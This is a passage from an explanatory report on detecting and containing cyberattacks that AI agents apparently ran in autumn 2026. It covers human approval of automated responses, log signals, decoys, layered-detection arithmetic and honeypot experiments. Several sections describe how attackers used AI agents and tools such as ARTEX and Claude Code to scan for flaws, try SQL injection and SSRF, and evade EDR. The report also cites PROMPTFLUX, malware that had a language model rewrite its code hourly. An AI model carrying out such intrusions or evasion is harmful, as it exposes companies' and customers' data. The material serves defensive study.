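Automation can also do damage through updates. On 17 November 2026, an internal communications system that employees used to share classified information failed at the US National Security Agency. ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, saw no sign of a cyberattack. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that Clayton and several other sources attributed the failure to patching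 flaws in PHP.

Clayton expects more outages. "We are going to have glitches, gaps, interruptions in service," he said on 22 November, as quoted in Francis's *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages* (2026). According to Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026), he reasons that companies and agencies have to modernize ageing systems to make them more secure, and that this work will inevitably interrupt some services.

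The NSA's outage is evidence against hurried patching, but it is unclear whether automation contributed. A script could make such an accident worse by installing a bad update on every server before anybody notices, but it could also make one less likely by running the test and keeping the old version every time.

Updating in stages is a reasonable compromise. Suppose a company has 200 servers. The software updates 2 and watches them for half an hour, then updates 20 and watches those for an hour, then does the rest. An update that fails quickly takes down 2 servers instead of 200. The two pauses add an hour and a half, which fits within the probing model's 5.6-hour limit for attackers who test a weakness once a day. This approach would miss faults that only appear under a full day's load.

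### Which actions need a person

A company can let software act alone when a mistake would affect few people and someone could undo it quickly.

| Task | Software can act alone | A person should approve |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed systems | Scan; warn the owner; close a new server that has no owner | Take a service offline that customers use |
| Updates | Update office laptops and servers with a spare, in stages | Update the only machine that takes orders or controls equipment |
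| Alerts | Collect facts; set the priority; call the person on duty | Permanently silence a type of alert |
| Machines | Isolate one laptop | Isolate the Windows directory or the order system |
| Sessions | Ask for a new login; end one user's sessions | Lock out a whole department or all administrators |
| Administrator rights | Withdraw rights when time is up; grant routine ones | Grant rights over backups or the directory |

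Deleting data and wiping machines always need a person, because nobody can reverse them and they may destroy evidence.

Two limits make the automatic actions safer. First, an isolation can expire after an hour unless someone confirms it, provided the software calls that person straight away. If nobody answers, keeping a laptop isolated is better than releasing an intruder. Second, the software should stop after a set number of isolations, perhaps five in an hour, and alert someone, because a faulty rule could otherwise shut down the office.

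The decision adds zero to the response-time sum because managers make it in advance, when they approve the rule, much as Nawa wants them to agree beforehand on when to stop a service. It is less clear how this fits the NCO's wish for a person to confirm the final decision when AI is involved. A temporary isolation that a person reviews within the hour seems to respect that wish, while a permanent ban by software would not.

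Some fixed rules can block an attack even if defenders don't notice it in time to respond. In Unit 42's case, the intruder tried to plant backdoors in the files that configure the victim's cloud systems. A branch-protection rule, which restricts who can change such files and how, stopped the attempt.

### Sellers and tests

Most of the companies arguing for automation sell it. CrowdStrike's chief executive declared breakout time dead on 1 September, and the next day the company presented AI agents that it says cut investigations from hours to minutes (CrowdStrike, 2026). Palo Alto Networks, Vectra AI, Tenable and Prophet Security also have products to sell. On 19 October, Trend Micro (2026) announced an initiative of up to 10 billion yen to modernize the security of individuals and small and medium-sized companies in Japan, including additional access to the AI features of its platform, TrendAI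 Vision One. This could help companies that have nobody on duty at night, but it may also leave them dependent on a product they later have to pay for.

These companies also investigate many intrusions, so their figures are useful. The bias is more likely to be in what they choose to publish. A record of 27 seconds makes a better headline than the share of intruders that a 75-minute response would have caught, though that share would be more useful to a buyer. Hugging Face is a more credible source, since security products are not its main business and its account of the attack includes a failure of its own system. But it is only one company, and it has far more AI expertise than most.

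Independent testing of the whole chain is harder to find. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs public evaluations that test security products against an imitation of a known attacker. These are useful for comparing what products detect or block, but they don't show how long a particular company would take to contain an intruder, or how many of its employees the software would cut off.

High detection rates also take many tests to verify. A product that detects 99% of attacks has about a 5% chance of catching 300 staged attacks in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the rate is at least 99% therefore needs about 300 attacks without a miss, and a demonstration with ten attacks is weak evidence of such a rate.

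False alarms are much easier to measure. A company can run the software for a month with blocking turned off, so that it only records what it would have cut off. With 10,000 sessions a day and a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the month would produce about 1,500 false alarms, enough to see which employees and programs the software would disrupt. The team can then stage a harmless intrusion with a test account on a Sunday night and time the alert, triage, decision and containment separately. If the alert takes 40 minutes to appear, the company should shorten that delay before it pays for faster triage.

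## Whether attacks run by AI agents can be detected in time

A staged intrusion on a Sunday night shows how quickly a company detects an attack its own team designed. It doesn't show how well the company would detect a real attack, which affects the value of both responses to fast attacks. Software can't cut off an intruder it doesn't recognize. Closing weaknesses works even when nobody notices the attack, so it becomes more valuable if detection is unreliable.

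"In time" here means before the intruder has copied the data. An alarm a week later can still help investigators and perhaps the next target.

### What the logs showed

GMO Cybersecurity suspected that attackers were using AI before it had examined an attack server. Umebayashi's *日本企業狙う不正アクセスにAI* (2026) describes the firm's mid-October blog post about attackers who used AI to look for flaws in software versions that the public vulnerability notices did not list. The post also covered attackers who switched among hundreds of network addresses so that security devices could not block them. Daiki Fukumori, who heads the firm's cybercrime centre, considered it almost certain that the attackers had used AI, based on research into telling human from AI attacks by their logs. Umebayashi does not say which features of the logs that research relies on or how often the method is wrong. Switching addresses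 is weak evidence of AI by itself, since an ordinary script can do it too.

GMO Cybersecurity noted that the later discovery of ARTEX confirmed this reading of the logs. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and a method that is wrong half the time could also have got it right.

Cyber Security Cloud, a Japanese website security company, published a more detailed analysis on 9 October. In *国内で相次ぐ不正アクセス、AIエージェントによる攻撃の可能性*, Nishikawa (2026) started from two network addresses that the security firm Macnica had flagged, and searched Cyber Security Cloud's partial records from 18 September to 8 October. Nishikawa found more than 1,200 requests sent from 326 addresses in about 40 minutes. An identifier in the requests stayed the same while the addresses changed, so Nishikawa attributed them all to one attacker.

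In Nishikawa's example, the attacker first tried to get past the login with SQL injection, which means entering database commands into an input field. When that failed, the attacker logged in with an account apparently created beforehand and tried injection again on the pages behind the login. When that failed too, the attacker looked for a way to take other customers' loyalty points, then left and did not return on another day.

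Nishikawa suspects an AI agent or something like it. There were too many requests for a person to have sent, but they lacked the bursts and fixed order of an ordinary attack tool, and each step seemed to depend on the server's last response. Nishikawa calls this an inference and found no direct trace of AI. A person with a few good scripts might leave similar logs. But JPCERT/CC later listed both starting addresses in a study that confirmed attackers' use of AI, which makes the inference more plausible.

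Well-written code on the website seems to have blocked this attacker's first two steps without relying on an alarm. This supports closing known weaknesses first.

Other specialists reached similar conclusions about the autumn as a whole. One expert told ITmedia that outsiders cannot establish whether a particular attacker used AI, but that it would be unnatural to assume none had (*止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの“超高速攻撃”か*, 2026). Specialists from three security firms jointly found AI misuse harder to deny than to accept (Inoue, *「異常な事態」、AI悪用は「否定する方が難しい状況」*, 2026). A company's software has a harder task than judging a wave of attacks, as these specialists did, because it has to decide about one session at a time.

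### What JPCERT/CC found on the attack servers

JPCERT/CC examined the attackers' machines and describes three servers in *連続不正アクセス事案の攻撃手法に関する調査*, published on 15 October 2026. It reports that the attackers used AI to scan for known flaws and to attack through APIs.

The first held Android apps made for users outside Japan. The attacker had taken them apart and checked the APIs behind them for server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider make a company's server fetch an address the outsider chooses. A script on the machine apparently tested for this by answering requests with a redirect. A defender might notice the test in outgoing traffic, because an API server that normally contacts three payment companies would contact an unfamiliar address.

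The second server held more Android apps and tools for analysing them. Much of this work leaves no trace at the target company, since anybody can download a public app and study it on their own computer. The company can first detect the attacker when requests reach its API.

JPCERT/CC found no direct connection between the third server and the autumn's leaks. The server held files for attacking databases, mail gateways and Jenkins, a tool for building software. It also held web shells apparently planted inside target networks and traces of attempts to get around endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches individual machines for suspicious programs. A company should therefore treat it as an alert in itself when a machine's EDR stops reporting, and keep network logs where an intruder on that machine cannot change them.

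The Straits Times reported that JPCERT/CC had counted roughly 1,000 suspected servers by 14 November, and that one of them contained traces of an Anthropic programming tool. The count shows that defenders can find such servers in large numbers, but not how many attacks came from them or how many targets noticed.

### Request rate and breadth

The simplest signal is a visitor who makes too many requests too quickly. Many sites count requests per network address, but in Nishikawa's case the 1,200 requests came to fewer than four per address in 40 minutes, so a limit of 100 requests an hour for each address would never have been reached. A count by the shared identifier would have reached 100 in a little over three minutes.

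The team should therefore count requests by account, session and device as well as by address. This works only if the requests share something the team records. Counting all requests to the site avoids that limit, but is more useful on sites with little traffic. Thirty extra requests a minute would quadruple the traffic of a shop that normally gets ten, but add only 1% on a site that gets 3,000.

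Another clue is the range of things a visitor requests. A customer may look at 20 products, but will hardly ever request a backup file, an administration page and another customer's receipt within a few minutes. A wide search produces many errors, so Nishikawa recommends looking for hours with an unusual number of error codes. Response size is also a clue. If a login API normally returns 200 bytes for a failure and 900 for a success, a 40,000-byte reply is worth checking because it may contain somebody's data.

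Error codes can raise an alarm while the attacker is still searching. An oversized response appears later, when some data may already have been stolen, but it can still reveal a theft in its first minute. Neither signal works if the attacker already knows exactly which request to send. Both also cause false alarms when a new version of the app has a bug or a sale increases traffic.

### Patterns repeated across targets

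A probe that looks harmless to one company may look suspicious once 20 companies compare their logs. Ordinary automated attacks are easy to recognize this way because every infected machine follows the same script, so one shared signature can stop them all. In a May report led by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect this method to work less well against agents that adapt at each step.

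Nishikawa's findings partly support them. What appeared to be the same attacker used a well-known SQL injection scanner in some cases, and simple command-line requests or the networking functions of a programming language for phone apps in others. Nishikawa also saw no address attacking several sites at once. The attacker's aims may be more consistent than the tools. The servers GMO Cybersecurity described each concentrated on particular sectors, so when one gift-card company reports an attack, the others have good reason to check their logs the same day.

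Comparing data between companies takes time. Macnica published its list of addresses on 7 October, and Cyber Security Cloud published its results two days later, after searching records that went back to 18 September. Two days is quick for an exchange between companies but far too slow to protect the first target, so the comparison helps those the attacker hasn't reached yet.

JPCERT/CC contacts organizations that it identifies as possible targets. A small company can prepare by publishing a security contact that somebody monitors even at weekends. Anyone who gets a call claiming to be from JPCERT/CC should check that it's genuine by ringing back on JPCERT/CC's published number.

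Model providers can sometimes see a pattern of attacks that no single target can. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, Anthropic detected a campaign in September 2025 against about 30 organizations, in which agents did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic could see the campaign because the attackers ran it through Claude Code. The attackers in South Korea connected ARTEX to models from DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and xAI, according to Umebayashi, so each company could have seen at most part of the operation. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider can see how they use it.

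### Known addresses and files

Indicators of compromise offer the fastest detection when they match, since a firewall can check an address against a list in a fraction of a second. But they only cover what somebody has already found and published. GMO Cybersecurity inferred that attackers set up a new host for each campaign, so this autumn's list may be of little use against the next campaign.

Detecting malicious files is similarly difficult. A traditional signature identifies a file by its exact contents or a distinctive part of them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google documented in 2025, which contained an instruction for a language model to rewrite the malware's entire code every hour. A signature of one version might be out of date within hours. A company scanning its own machines for ARTEX would probably find nothing, even during an attack, because the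 platform runs on the attacker's server.

Old indicators can still lead to new ones. Blocking Macnica's two addresses would have done little against someone with 326, but Nishikawa searched for those two and found the shared identifier, which led to the other addresses. The team should follow up any match the same way, by reading the requests before and after it and looking for an account or device they share. Like JPCERT/CC, Nishikawa warns against blocking someone because of a match alone.

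### Unusual behaviour after login

Nawa's advice to watch what an account retrieves after login applies to accounts the attacker registered openly as well as to stolen ones.

Suppose a support employee at the invented retailer opens about 60 customer records a day, and the software suspends any support account that opens 200. An intruder who reads one record a second would trigger the rule in three minutes and 20 seconds. If the shop has 200,000 customers, the intruder would have seen the records of 0.1% of them before the suspension blocked access to the rest.

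The rule limits the loss even if it never triggers an alert. At 199 records a day, one account would need about two years and nine months to read the whole list. With 85 accounts, as many as the attackers got into in Taiwan, it would take 12 days. A limit on each account alone would miss that theft, so the team also needs a limit on the total for all support accounts.

Some actions can be detected without a threshold. If a server refuses an account's request for another customer's points, the customer is already protected, and a second refusal for the same account is worth an alert. But a server with a broken permission check treats the request as valid and records a success, so behavioural detection is weakest against vulnerabilities that have not been fixed.

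Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that detection is also difficult because companies increasingly run their own AI agents for IT administration, and a hostile agent can use the same tools and APIs. Much of the normal traffic inside a company will soon be faster than a person could produce. Each authorized agent should therefore have its own account, with a written list of the systems it may use. If the agent that updates product prices then opens the payroll database, the software can flag it, whatever its speed.

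### Decoys

A decoy is a system, file or credential that no legitimate user has reason to touch, and a decoy machine is called a honeypot. An intruder who tries a decoy password sets off an alarm that needs little interpretation, whereas the session monitoring described earlier flagged 25 harmless sessions for every hostile one.

Attackers in the autumn were looking for configuration files, so a team can leave a decoy database password in one. The password should open nothing, and the team should record every attempt to use it. A decoy account in Active Directory can help detect lateral movement. The team can also add an invented customer with a working email address to its customer list, because unexpected mail to that address can show later that somebody copied the list.

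How often an intruder touches one depends on the mix. Suppose an intruder finds 12 credentials, three of them decoys, and tries four at random. The chance of picking at least one decoy is

1 − (9/12 × 8/11 × 7/10 × 6/9) ≈ 75%

The alarm sounds when the intruder first picks a decoy, which may happen within minutes of the break-in and before the intruder reaches anything real. The decoys trigger no alarm in the remaining quarter of cases, or if the intruder needs no new credentials because the first compromised application can already read the customer database.

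A decoy on the public internet attracts constant scanning, so a visit to it is almost no evidence that anyone is targeting the company. Inside the network, the same decoy should receive no visitors except the company's own backup software and vulnerability scanner, which will find it in the first week and which the team has to exclude by name. The team should also isolate the decoy machine from real systems so that an intruder can't use it as another foothold.

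### The case for putting detection first

Mittelsteadt and colleagues divide the defence against hostile agents into four layers. Delay means slowing the spread of dangerous AI capabilities. Defend means hardening targets, which includes closing known weaknesses. Detect means identifying hostile agents, and disrupt means acting against them and their infrastructure. They want governments and companies to make detection a strategic priority, because defenders can't sort intrusions, adapt to a new method or take down an attacker's servers until they know these exist. They concede that some defences, such as secure coding, work without detection.

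They also cite modelling by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, in which modest improvements in detection sharply reduce an attacker's chances. A much simpler model than Lohn's shows why this could be so. Suppose an intruder has to get through a layer of defence and can keep trying. On each attempt, defenders detect and remove the intruder with probability d. If they don't, the attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance of ever getting through is

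p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + d)

With p at 5%, the results are as follows.

| Chance of detection per attempt | Gets through one layer | Gets through four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 49% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 31% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 17% | 0.08% |

Without detection, an attacker that keeps trying will eventually get through, so the layers only delay it. Even a 5% chance of detecting each attempt, which is low for an alarm, stops about 94% of intruders before they pass the fourth layer.

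Two of the model's assumptions favor defenders. The first is that each attempt gives the alarm a new chance to detect the attack, but an alarm that misses a method once may well miss it every time. The second is that detection removes the intruder. This is realistic inside a network, where the team can isolate a machine, but on a public website an attacker can return from another address after the team blocks the first.

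It also shows that closing weaknesses makes detection more effective. If repairs lower p from 5% to 1% while the chance of detecting each attempt stays at 5%, the share of intruders who pass one layer falls from 49% to 16%. This is because intruders need more attempts to get through, and each failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice them.

Some of the report's advice is for companies, but much of it concerns governments. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that policymakers have almost no empirical evidence for judging how autonomous attacks are changing the threat. They recommend public research on honeypots for agents and an international exchange where model providers and cloud companies would share signals. A company with one IT worker can agree with these recommendations and still put basic work first, such as deleting a test server.

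### Experiments on recognizing agents

In October 2024, Palisade Research, a US non-profit, started an early experiment, described in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, to test whether AI agents leave a recognizable trace. Palisade put decoy servers online and planted instructions in their replies that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack script would not. It also timed the answers, because a model can respond to an unexpected question within a second or two, faster than most people can type. In about three months, the decoys recorded more than 8 million attack attempts and eight potential AI agents.

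The researchers could not check who was behind the eight flagged attempts, so the experiment's error rate is unknown. A test that wrongly flagged one attempt in a million would have flagged about eight even if no agents had been present. Using two tests together makes false positives less likely, but it also means that an agent that ignored the planted instructions would probably go uncounted. The result is also nearly two years old, and the share of attacks involving agents has almost certainly risen since.

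Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite two further studies as early evidence of detectable signatures. One looks at what an observer can learn from AI agents' network traffic, and the other identifies coding agents from their work on GitHub. Neither tested detection of intruders in a company's network. A useful trial for defenders would mix agents, human penetration testers and ordinary customers on the same website, and ask analysts who don't know which is which to sort the logs. It should report separately how many agents the analysts missed and how many people they mistook for agents, because overall accuracy can be high even when many customers would be wrongly blocked.

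### Whether a defender needs to know that the attacker is an AI

In the first hour of an intrusion, it hardly matters whether the attacker is an AI agent or a person. A decoy password in use or a support account reading 200 records calls for containment either way. Masakatsu Morii, an emeritus professor at Kobe University, told INTERNET Watch in *「既知の脆弱性を対策すれば、AIが大きな脅威とは言いがたい」* (2026) that AI is a threat, but hardly a major one for those who deal properly with vulnerabilities. Fukumori is more worried about the people behind the agents. He thinks experienced attackers have studied the mismatches between attack and defence in detail and are using AI to exploit them.

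A filter built to block AI would also block legitimate agents, including the company's own and those that some customers now send to shop for them. The filter needs to check whether the visitor has permission. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose verifiable identifiers, a little like number plates, for agents that deal with critical infrastructure. An attacker wouldn't apply for one, but once most legitimate agents carried them, an agent without one would stand out.

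Knowing whether an agent ran the attack matters more after containment. If investigators identify the model the attacker used, its provider may be able to close the attacker's account and warn other targets. Evidence of an agent is also a reason to search for several ways back in, as in the intrusion Unit 42 investigated, though a careful team would do that after any serious break-in. Governments need to know how many attacks involve agents before they can decide how much to spend on defending against them. They can wait weeks for that count, but a company must decide much sooner whether to cut off a suspicious account.
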